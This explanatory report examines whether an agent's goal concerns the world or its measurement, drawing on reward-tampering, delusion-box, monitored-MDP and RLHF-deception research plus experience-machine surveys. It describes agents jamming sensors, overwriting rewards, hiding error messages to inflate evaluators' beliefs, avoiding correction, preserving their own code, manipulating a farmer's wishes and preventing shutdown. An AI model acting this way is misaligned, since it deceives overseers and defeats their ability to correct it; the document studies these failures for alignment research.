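# Whether an agent's goal is about the world or about the measurement of it

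## Two goals that look the same: the state and its report

An agent often has no direct access to what it pursues and relies on instruments such as a camera, a gauge, a person's rating or a test score. Its goal can be about the state of the world that the instrument measures or about the instrument's output. Both goals call for the same actions while the instrument works and nobody interferes with it, so the difference is easy to miss. They call for different actions once the agent can change the output without changing the state. This matters to artificial intelligence researchers because they train systems on measurements of success and hope the systems will pursue the success itself. Philosophers meet a version of the problem when they ask what makes a thought refer to a distant object, and neuroscientists meet one when they ask why an animal that learns from reward comes to value anything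 other than reward.

In this report, the *referent* is the state of the world that someone means a goal to be about. The *signal* is any measurement of the referent, such as a sensor reading, a human label or a score.

### A tank, a pump and a gauge

A robot's job is to keep a water tank full. It cannot see into the tank, but a gauge on the outside shows the level. The full tank is the referent and the gauge reading is a signal.

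The robot is an *agent*, something that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the textbook version as a loop in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The robot's *observation* is the gauge reading. *Reward* is the number that a training process or environment returns to a learning system after it acts. Suppose a small program returns a reward of 1 when the gauge reads "full" and 0 otherwise.

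The water level itself never arrives as an observation. The robot has to infer it, which makes the level a *latent variable*. It does the inferring with a *world-model*, an internal model of how the world is and how the robot's actions change it. The robot's model holds three facts:

- Pumping fills the tank with probability 0.9.
- The gauge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the tank is full.
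- The robot can jam the gauge so that it always reads "full", but a robot that does this instead of pumping leaves the tank full with probability only 0.2.

A *utility function* represents an agent's preferences by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. One robot's utility function gives 1 to every outcome with a full tank, while another's gives 1 to every outcome with a "full" reading, and both give 0 to the rest. Each robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, which here is the probability of getting an outcome that scores 1. Saying that a robot "wants" a full tank means that it ranks actions this way, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

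The scores for a full tank come straight from the model: 0.9 for pumping, 0.2 for jamming. The score of pumping for a "full" reading takes one step more, because the gauge can read "full" correctly or by mistake:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

Jamming makes the reading certain, so it scores 1. The table adds a robot that does nothing, on the assumption that idling also leaves the tank full with probability 0.2.

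| Action | Probability of a full tank | Probability of a "full" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Jam the gauge | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Do nothing | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The robot that wants a full tank runs the pump, while the robot that wants a "full" reading jams the gauge. The second robot would jam the gauge even if the pump never failed, because pumping would still produce a "full" reading only 95% of the time. The two robots agree on every number in the table and differ only in which column they maximise.

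If the gauge is behind a locked panel, the robots can no longer jam it. When an action fills the tank with probability *p*, the chance of a "full" reading is 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.9*p*. This rises with *p*, so any action that is better for the tank is also better for the reading. Both robots therefore rank their remaining options in the same order, and both pump. An observer could watch them for years without being able to tell them apart. A more accurate gauge would not help, because the same argument holds for any gauge that is right more than half the time.

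The same difficulty arises with language models, which are trained using a *grader*, the person, program or model that scores their output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model pursuing the grader's judgment behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

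Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, presents a toy learning problem similar to the locked panel. An agent is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. It receives input from a camera, and a person rewards it by pressing a button on seeing the apricot. Latent variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and the goal is E₁, whether the apricot is on the plate. During training, the designers limit the agent's actions to a narrow range in which only some of the variables change, the others stay at zero, and the reward equals E₁. Afterwards, the designers widen the range. The agent can now change the variables that had stayed at zero, and some of their settings produce reward without an apricot on the plate, more easily than putting one there would. In the tank example, E₁ is the level, and the gauge's mechanism is one of the variables that never changed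 in training.

The entry predicts that an agent trained by ordinary methods would make apricots at first and take the easier route once it became available, though the entry also says that nobody had run the test. To count as a solution, the agent must use its new powers to get more of E₁, so merely ignoring them is not enough.

### The chain from the level to the learner

The gauge reading is only one of several things that a full tank brings about in training. Laid out in order, the causes run like this:

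robot's action → water level → gauge reading → reward → change to the learner

The last link is learning. After each reward, the training process adjusts the robot's internal settings to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely.

A capable robot could intervene at any point in the chain. Pumping changes the level, and jamming changes the reading. The robot might also rewrite the program that converts readings into reward, or alter the training code that uses the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two of these interventions. Jamming the gauge is tampering with the *input* to the reward function, since the program still runs as written but on false information. Rewriting the program is tampering with the reward function itself. The paper analyses both with causal diagrams and a rule under which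 a reward-maximising agent can have a reason to influence a variable, as a means to reward, only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the reward. An arrow runs from the robot's action to the gauge, so the robot may have a reason to jam it. The locked panel removes that arrow. A diagram can rule out such a reason, but it cannot establish that the agent has one.

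A goal can attach to any point in the chain, just as an action can enter at any point. The robot might want the tank full, the needle at "full", a reward of 1, or the change in its own settings that follows a reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motivations training tends to strengthen, makes the general point with a causal graph for a coding agent. One can place any candidate motivation at a node and ask whether an agent that pursued it would act in ways that training reinforces. As long as pumping is the only way to move anything along the chain, a robot with any of these four goals pumps, collects the same rewards and receives the same reinforcement.

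The chain also has side branches. For example, the computer might write each reward to a log file that affects nothing else. A robot that edited the log would gain nothing in training. But a robot that wanted a high number in the log, and could not edit it, would pump like the others, because the level affects both the logged number and the reward. Other goals lie past the end of the chain. A robot might pump because it wants something it can achieve only if it stays in service. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection and deliberation might shape its motivations, and that this might turn out to be the dominant cause. The chain is best read as a map of where a goal could sit, not as a prediction of which position a trained system will end up with.

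A goal can also mix the reading and the level. Suppose a robot gives weight *w* to the reading and 1 − *w* to the level. Jamming then scores 0.2 + 0.8*w* and pumping scores 0.9 − 0.04*w*, so the robot jams only if *w* is above 5/6. Even a robot that gives 80% of its weight to the reading will leave an unlocked gauge alone, so declining to jam is weaker evidence about its goal than it seems.

No physical fact makes the water level the proper referent of the goal. The farmer who owns the tank may want it full only for the sake of the crops, in which case the level is itself a rough signal of how the crops will do. Whether something is a referent or a signal depends on what the designer had in mind.

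### False beliefs, wanted readings and evidence

A robot that stands idle beside an empty tank and a gauge that reads "full" may want the reading, or it may want a full tank and have a *false belief* about the level. Suppose the robot wants a full tank, initially thinks the tank is full with probability 0.2, and believes the gauge is right 95% of the time. It does not know that a vandal has jammed the gauge. One "full" reading raises its estimate to 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83. A second raises it to about 0.99 if the robot treats the gauge's errors as independent, so it leaves the pump off. If the robot then learns about the vandal, its estimate drops back to 0.2 and it starts to pump. A robot that wants the reading would stay idle after the same news, because the gauge already reads "full" and pumping would not improve the reading.

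The robot that jams the gauge on purpose knows that the tank is probably not full. After jamming the gauge, it sees "full" but still puts the probability of a full tank at 0.2, because a jammed gauge gives that reading whatever the level. More knowledge or better reasoning would only make the robot better at getting the reading it wants.

An agent can also pay close attention to a reading without wanting it. A robot that wants a full tank has good reason to watch the gauge, since the gauge is its evidence about the tank. After pumping, it estimates a 0.9 probability that the tank is full. If the gauge then shows "full", the estimate rises to 0.855/0.86, about 0.994, and the robot can stop. If the gauge shows anything else, the estimate falls to 0.045/0.14, about 0.32, and the robot should pump again. This robot would do well to repair a faulty gauge even if the gauge then stopped showing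 "full", whereas a robot that wants the "full" reading would be worse off after that repair.

A robot could also want its own estimate of the level to be high, which is easy to confuse with wanting the level itself to be high. It would then want to *believe* that the tank is full. Demski and Garrabrant sketch a deliberately crude agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that pursues the goal, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the goal-pursuing part becomes much more capable than the other, it may find that the easiest way to do well is to fool the part that forms beliefs. A robot that wants a full tank must also rely on its estimate when it chooses, because it has nothing else to go on. But its utility function takes the level as input, so a plan to corrupt the estimate scores badly, because its present world-model predicts that the level would stay the same.

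### Where the question arose

The question took its modern form in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward. The standard theory defines a good agent as one that collects as much reward as possible, and it assumes that the designer can choose rewards so that collecting them amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. They distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task, from the *observed* reward, the number the agent receives. Theorists had worried for years about what is usually called *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of the observed reward so that it indicates success, instead of achieving that success.

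Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a research agenda for advanced machine-learning systems, described what was missing as an "environmental goal", a goal about the agent's surroundings rather than its sensory data. Their example was the difference between having a sandwich in the room and tricking the sensors into registering one. They also made a useful distinction between a utility function, which in their usage scores elements of the agent's own world-model, and reward, which is part of what the agent perceives. Arbital recast the problem as "pointing" an AI at a particular latent cause of its sense data.

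Abram Demski used the phrase "stable pointers to value" in 2017. His follow-up, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, applies the idea to a system that learns from examples what it is to build a bridge. If the system learns a test of camera images, a video of a bridge held in front of the camera can pass. If it learns a test of its model of the physical situation, the video should fail, because the model contains a screen but no bridge. The two tests correspond to the two columns of the tank table.

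John Wentworth borrowed the name for *The Pointers Problem*, which widens the question from artificial agents to the people whose wishes they are supposed to serve. He argued that most of what people care about consists of latent variables in their own world-models, and that people care about the variables' true values rather than their own estimates of them. The pointers problem is to say what those variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's world-model. The tank is an easy case because its water level exists and someone can check it directly.

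## Valuing states that can never be observed or checked

The farmer can check the water level by lifting the lid of the tank, but people also want things they cannot check. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. A friend may want that person to have a happy life and never find out whether they did. Such a goal may make no sense if people care only about how their own lives feel, because the friend would then really want peace of mind. It may also make no sense if an agent that can act only on its estimates can have goals only about those estimates.

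### The experience machine

The best-known argument that people care about more than experience is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain to produce any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces a 1989 version in which the choice is for life and the person forgets having made it. Their experiences would no longer reflect what happens in the world, and they would never find out.

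Nozick's target was hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. The argument goes like this:

1. Life in the machine would feel at least as good as life outside it.
2. Most reasonable people would still choose reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
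4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for people for its own sake, so hedonism is false.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out steps 2 and 3 in much the same way. Step 4 is the boldest because it infers what is valuable from what people value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fails as a strict deduction, since most people value wealth but it doesn't follow that everyone should. But a goal about unobserved states requires only step 3.

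Several surveys test steps 2 and 3. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's story by asking students to imagine they were already in the machine and could leave. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave students the original story and then tried to write a fairer one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made life inside and outside the machine equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked whether it matters if friends and family plug in too.

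| Scenario | Survey | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's story | Weijers, 2013 | 16% |
| Already inside; real life is a prison sentence | De Brigard | 87% |
| Already inside; real life is a millionaire's in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| A stranger who has spent half his life inside and was happier there | Weijers, 2013 | 55% |
| The same stranger, equally happy either way | Rowland | 10% |
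| A reworded offer to oneself | Weijers, 2018 | 42% |
| The same offer, with family and friends in machines of their own | Weijers, 2018 | 68% |

De Brigard attributed his results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. This bias would make people want to stay in reality, and often in the machine if they imagine they are already there. The bias is probably real, but its size is easy to overstate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed story, but doesn't mention that reality in that version was a maximum-security prison. De Brigard's groups also had only 24 students each. Weijers later broke down the 40-point gap between Nozick's story and his own fairer one. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 points, having people choose for a stranger accounted for 12, and saying the stranger had already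 spent half his life in the machine accounted for another 12.

Rowland had a different objection to the stranger's story. Its machine is also much more enjoyable than reality, so someone who picks the machine may value reality but value pleasure more. When people would be equally happy in either, 73 of 81 chose reality. Critics reply that choosing reality then means giving up no happiness, so even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true loses nothing by picking it. The survey also had no option for "it makes no difference". But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said they would have chosen that option, while most wrote that reality matters in itself.

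The freebie problem limits what the survey can show about how much people value reality. But equal happiness is the right comparison for determining what people's goals are about, because it holds the signal fixed and changes only the state behind it. The 2018 results suggest that some of the attachment is to particular people rather than to reality in general. Even so, someone who wants their actual family rather than an enhanced simulation wants something that no experience could guarantee.

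### Desires that come true out of sight

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described meeting a stranger on a train and coming to strongly want her to succeed in life. They part and never meet again. If she does succeed, Parfit's desire has come true, but it seems odd to say that his own life has gone better as a result.

This is a problem for the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. One response is to count only desires about one's own life, which leaves the stranger out. Another is to count only the *belief* that one is getting what one wants. On that view an undetected deception doesn't harm its victim, which many people find hard to accept. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, wrongly believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. His life seems worse than that of a man who really was loved and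 respected, even though the two lives felt the same.

Intuitions about these cases are not very stable. Weijers remarks that people without philosophical training confidently answer the general question of whether an event they never experience can make their life worse, then often contradict themselves when asked about being insulted behind their back.

The dispute is about who benefits. Parfit's desire came true if the stranger succeeded, but whether that was good for Parfit is a separate question. A utility function ranks outcomes without measuring whether the agent gains anything from them. So someone can hold that Parfit gained nothing from the stranger's success and still agree that her success was what he wanted.

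### Why acting on estimates does not make them the goal

The other objection is that a robot chooses using only its estimates, so it may seem that it can aim only for a high expected utility.

The objection confuses the number used to compare actions with the thing that the number estimates. Let *u* be a utility function that depends on the level, *a* an action and *o* a reading that might follow. The law of total expectation, a basic rule of probability, gives

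E[*u* | *a*] = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × E[*u* | *o*, *a*]

The left side is the expected utility of the action. The right side scores each possible reading by the expected utility given both that reading and the action, then averages the scores, weighted by how likely each reading is. A goal about the level therefore gives the same choices as a suitable scoring of readings, as long as the score takes account of the action that produced them.

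In the tank example, if the reading after pumping is "full", the tank is full with probability 0.994. After any other reading, the probability is 0.32. The average is 0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.32 = 0.90, the probability that pumping fills the tank. Suppose a designer uses those two probabilities as fixed scores for the readings, whatever the robot does. Jamming guarantees a "full" reading, so it scores 0.994 and beats pumping. If the score accounts for the jamming, a "full" reading scores only 0.2.

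| Action | Score ignores the action | Score accounts for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Jam the gauge | 0.994 | 0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The careless score is also wrong about doing nothing, but it still ranks pumping higher. Its error changes the robot's choice only when jamming is possible.

The equation shows that the objector is partly right. For any goal about the level, some scoring of readings and actions produces identical behaviour, so choices made under one fixed world-model cannot show which of the two an agent has. The two can lead to different choices when the model changes. Suppose that pumping reduces utility by 0.3. Pumping is then worth 0.6 and idling 0.2, so a robot that wants a full tank pumps, and so does a robot with the equivalent fixed list of scores. Then both learn that a vandal has jammed the gauge at "full". The robot that wants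 a full tank recalculates the values, gets 0.6 and 0.2 again, and keeps pumping. On the old list, a "full" reading is worth 0.994 − 0.3 = 0.69 after pumping and 0.83 after idling, so the other robot stops.

This depends on the robot knowing what its actions do. If it wrongly believes that a lever doesn't affect the gauge, it will trust a reading that the lever has distorted.

### Valuing people one will never think about

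A goal about the whole world may seem to require an impossible calculation. Nobody can work out how happy everyone alive is, and a person will never even think about most of the others.

But an agent only has to compare its options. Suppose that a farmer has a thousand tanks, that total utility is the sum *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀₀ of a term for each tank, and that a robot can reach only the first. For any two actions *a* and *b*,

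E[*u* | *a*] − E[*u* | *b*] = E[*u*₁ | *a*] − E[*u*₁ | *b*]

The other 999 terms are the same on both sides and cancel, so the robot can value every tank without ever forming a belief about most of them. *The Pointers Problem* describes a world-model that works this way. It covers a very large world, but the agent fills in a part only when a decision requires it. This works less well if the terms don't simply add up. If the farmer needed at least 500 full tanks to get through the summer, the value of filling one would depend on the others, and the robot would need at least a rough idea of how many were full.

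The cancelling terms also don't affect behaviour. If a person's actions can't affect a stranger's happiness, those actions can't show how much the person values it. The value is still meaningful because it would affect behaviour if circumstances changed. If someone ran a pipe to the second tank, a robot that values that tank would start filling it, while a robot that values only the first would not.

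### Maximising a reward that stops arriving

This problem arises in practice in reinforcement learning, because a learner's task may continue when nobody is there to reward it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody rebukes the robot, but the spill is as undesirable as it would be if the owner were home.

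A *Markov decision process* is the standard formal version of the loop of action, observation and reward. The agent sees the current state in full, and the next state depends only on that state and the action. Parisi and colleagues put a *monitor* between the agent and the reward. The environment still generates a reward *r*ᵉ at every step, but the agent sees only what the monitor passes on, which may be a blank. The monitor also has a reward of its own, *r*ᵐ, such as a small charge for asking to be watched. The agent's task is to maximise

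Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (*r*ᵉₜ + *r*ᵐₜ)

where γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum contains the reward that the environment generated, whether or not the agent saw it. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, justify this with a supervisor who leaves the room: the task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

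The hard part is what to do with a blank. Parisi and colleagues tried several answers on a grid of nine cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, −10 for stepping on certain penalty cells and −0.2 for each step under monitoring. The best policy is to avoid the penalty cells, reach the goal and leave the monitor off. The results were the same across 100 runs:

- An agent that read a blank as zero walked over the penalty cells unmonitored, as if the penalties did not exist, and asked for monitoring only when it was about to reach the goal.
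- An agent that learned nothing from steps with a blank ended up always seeking monitoring. In a version where a button switched the monitor on and off, it moved at random whenever the monitor was off.
- An agent that kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each state and action, and used that average to fill in the blanks, found the best policy in every version.

The successful agent works because its averages depend on the state of the grid and not on the state of the monitor. Once it has seen the −10 penalty, it counts that penalty even when it can't observe it. This is a small example of an agent pursuing something it does not currently observe. A follow-up led by Parisi, *Beyond Optimism* (2024), gives another example, in which the best policy is to walk to the last cell of a corridor with monitoring off and collect a reward the agent never observes.

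The averaging method handles missing reports but doesn't protect against false ones. Parisi and colleagues prove that it converges on the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every situation, every reward is visible at some point, and the monitor is *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the real reward or a blank. A jammed gauge breaks the last condition because it shows a wrong number. In the paper's own example, a monitor that limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1 makes a loop that loses 8 points look as good as one that breaks even.

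Later work has mostly dealt with rewards that are hard or impossible to observe. Learning agents often explore by assuming that untried actions are good, and *Beyond Optimism* shows that this can fail when the agent never observes a reward that would correct the assumption. Kazemipour and colleagues make their agent cautious about actions whose reward it may never observe. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) criticizes the running averages, which need at least one visible reward for every combination of state and action. If nobody ever watches a household robot water the plants, for example, the robot would have to infer from its experience with the dishes that spilling water is also bad when watering plants.

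### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies false reports in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a system learns from the comparisons what to aim for. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything relevant, but Lang and colleagues assume that a person sees only some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers whichever option looks better under that belief. A system that learns from these comparisons in the standard way maximises how good its behaviour looks.

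Let *J* be the true average value of a way of behaving and *J*_obs its average value as the person estimates it. The estimate can be too high in some cases and too low in others. If *E*⁺ is the average overestimate and *E*⁻ the average underestimate, then

*J*_obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

The behaviour that looks best has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the behaviour that is best, provided neither is best on both measures. Its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must therefore be larger. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, the behaviour that looks best must have at least one of two effects. It makes the person overestimate more, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or it makes the person underestimate less at a cost to the real task, which they call *overjustification*.

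Jamming the gauge is deceptive inflation. If the farmer rates the robot by the gauge and assumes the robot pumped, jamming raises the average overestimate from about 0.04 to 0.80. Overjustification is less sinister, and Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. In one case, the assistant can suppress error messages. When no message appears, the person can't tell whether an installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or the assistant never tried to install anything. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In the other case, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the person is too suspicious of a missing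 message, the assistant learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. In simulations, the assistant switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the first case, and nearly always did in the second.

If the person knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, *J*_obs would equal *J* by the law of total expectation, and the problem would disappear. Such a person would score each observation in light of the actions behind it, as in the careful score for the tank, and could give correct feedback without looking at the log. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since people ask for feedback-trained assistants partly because they can't follow everything the assistant does.

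A more modest fix is for the learning system to model what the person believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. Standard training failed in all four of their test settings, and the corrected version found the best behaviour in three. It failed in a setting of the error-hiding case, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. One can therefore infer only an average value for the two outcomes from the person's choices. A system could put an enormous value on success with the errors suppressed and still fit every choice the person would ever make. The evidence had the same gap in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

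## Wireheading and sensor tampering as errors about what the goal refers to

The assistant that hides error messages and the robot that jams its gauge both improve a report without improving the thing it reports on. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their own brains. Here the term covers such interference with any signal, not only the reward.

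Writers define wireheading differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) includes any interference with how rewards are computed or observed. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for overwriting the reward on its way into the learning algorithm, and gives separate names to fooling the sensors and to changing the reward function. The choice of label matters less than the distinction between tampering with a measure and choosing a poor one. If the robot drops stones into the tank until the water reaches the top, the gauge correctly shows a high level. Nobody has tampered with the gauge, but the farmer has chosen a poor measure of stored water. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues that a poor measure needs to be replaced with a better one, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot gain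 control of the signal.

### How the goal's place in the chain determines the tampering

A physical device has to compute any reward, even one as abstract as the score in a board game. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) concludes that an agent with enough freedom of action could reach that device and give itself a high score. Whether it has a reason to depends on whether its goal refers to the water level, the gauge reading, or the reward computed from that reading.

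An intervention can serve a goal only if it affects the part of the causal chain that the goal is about. Suppose the farmer also reads the gauge and approves or disapproves of the robot's work.

| What the robot wants | Tampering that helps | Tampering that does not help |
|---|---|---|
| A full tank | None | Jamming the gauge, overwriting the reward |
| A "full" reading | Jamming the gauge | Overwriting the reward |
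| A high reward | Jamming the gauge, rewriting the reward program, setting the number directly | Editing a log of past rewards |
| The farmer's approval | Jamming the gauge, deceiving or pressuring the farmer | Overwriting the reward |

How a robot tampers is therefore some evidence about its goal. Jamming the gauge fits any of the last three goals, but if the robot rewrites the reward program and leaves the gauge alone, its goal is not the reading.

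Everitt and colleagues illustrate sensor tampering with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward program counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering each of the four visible squares with a fake diamond and then walking to the goal area.

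A second version of the grid shows why tampering alone doesn't prove that an agent wants the signal. Here the reward program wrongly favours rocks, and a person will correct it if the agent walks past. An agent that wants reward changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both. Another agent judges every plan by its present reward function and foresees that a correction would change what it does later, so it leaves the settings alone, avoids the person and goes on collecting rocks. Avoiding the person also counts as tampering under the paper's definition, but this agent does it to protect a goal about the world, which is to have rocks in the goal area.

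### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what different agents would do if they could rewrite everything they observe. They call any mechanism that allows this a *delusion box*. At each step the world produces an observation *o*ᵉ, and the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ)

where *d* is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action. At first *d* changes nothing. The agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power, and they have explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

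| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to replace the world with a predictable sequence |
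| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent compares two bounds. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the reward it expects per step, between 0 and 1, if it never uses the box. Using the box is worth more than *P*, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), a bound that assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). A robot that expects 0.86 per step from pumping without the box would switch by the time it was about 88% sure the box exists.

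The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence that the box exists. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent will try the box once it thinks there is a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. The prediction-seeking agent only has to learn that there is a box, and it makes fewer wrong predictions doing that than learning how the rest of the world works. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because the output of its own program contains no information about the world outside.

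Aslanides (2016) built small simulations of agents like these in *AIXIJS*. In one, a reward-maximising agent searches a maze for a square that dispenses reward. Another square rewrites the agent's senses so that every later observation carries a reward of roughly 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead and searches normally until the second square comes within that range. It then goes straight to it, and afterwards has no reason to prefer one action over another.

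In the simulations, however, two knowledge-seeking agents that sought surprising observations got stuck on a source of random noise and stopped exploring. A third, which valued changes in its own beliefs, explored normally. Surprise is only a signal of learning, and random noise can keep surprising an agent that learns nothing from it.

The name "goal-seeking" for Ring and Orseau's second agent can make their result look broader than it is. That agent's utility function takes only observations as input, so its goal was about the signal from the start, as were the goals of the reward-maximiser and the predictor. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts the delusion box as the natural way to extend wireheading to agents that receive no reward, but points to agents that do not use it because their utility functions score modelled states of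 the world.

The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box without losing touch with the world, because it needs to overwrite only its reward and can leave its other observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who, unlike a human one, can still reason and take in information. This matters in the second half of their paper, where the environment can overwrite the agent's own code. In a simple case, the replacement program would make the box output zero reward. The box guarantees full reward for as long as the original code runs, so the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The other two box users face a conflict, because to get what they want they have to overwrite the observations they need to detect threats.

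### Whose mistake it is

Ring and Orseau write that an agent that uses the delusion box is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job". Aslanides calls wireheading the rational choice, almost by definition, for an agent that wants to maximise reward. Both are right about such agents, because wireheading does get them what they want. A robot that wants a "full" reading correctly predicts that jamming the gauge will produce one, so it picks the best action by its own utility function.

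Something has gone wrong only relative to what the farmer wanted. The designer may have specified the wrong goal, for instance by writing a utility function that scores readings, or may have rewarded the right behaviour and still produced a system that learned a goal about readings. Rewriting the utility function fixes only the first error, because in the second nobody wrote the goal that the system learned. Everitt and colleagues analyse only the first. They call anything that optimises a reward signal a "reinforcement-learning agent", so their standard agent wants reward by definition. Their diagrams cannot show whether training a system with reward produces such an agent.

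An agent that wants the state can also fail, but through an ordinary mistaken belief. Hibbard imagines trying to dry his hair, mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, and shooting himself in the head. His goal was sound, and a correct belief about the object would have saved him. The robot that trusted the gauge jammed by the vandal made the same kind of mistake, and corrected it after learning about the vandal.

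An agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes can be mistaken about the goal itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers such an agent. After receiving a large reward, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute this. If the agent is trying to find out what the designers meant, it has made an error about what its goal refers to. The robot that simply wants the reading isn't trying to find out what anyone meant, so it hasn't made this error.

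The verdict can also change over time. Hibbard explains that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he can predict that he would stop valuing his health and family. Once addicted, he might see nothing to regret. His present goals give him a reason to avoid addiction, but they would not help him reverse it if someone else caused it.

### When the standard is a person

For most of these agents, the standard of success is a number or an observation. Demski's 2021 commentary on Wentworth's post (both titled *The Pointers Problem*) distinguishes these cases from harder ones in which the standard is a human being.

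In what Demski calls the *easy problem* of wireheading, an agent wants control of its reward button so that it can press it continuously. His solution requires someone to write down the right utility function. The agent then scores each plan with its current utility function before acting, instead of predicting how much reward the plan will bring. If that function values water in a tank, a plan to seize the button scores badly because it adds no water.

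The *hard problem* arises when nobody can specify the goal directly, so the designers tell the agent to learn a person's values and satisfy them. The agent may then change those values to make them easier to satisfy. Demski describes this as the risk that an AI might wirehead us, whereas in the easy problem it might wirehead itself. Suppose the robot's goal is to satisfy whatever the farmer wants this evening. He now wants a full tank, and pumping gives him one with probability 0.9. The robot could instead spend the day persuading him to be content with any level, which works with probability 0.95. If persuasion fails, the tank is still full with probability 0.2, so this plan satisfies him with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, and the robot prefers it to pumping. Persuasion can change what the farmer wants without telling him anything false about the tank.

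One response is to judge outcomes by the farmer's wishes at a particular time. If the robot serves his wishes as they are now, persuasion scores only 0.2, so the robot pumps. Its goal will change only as much as his wishes do. The designers could instead use his wishes at the moment they switch the robot on. That goal would be more stable, but the robot might then manipulate the farmer next year, or stop him from shutting it down, to satisfy the wishes he had this year.

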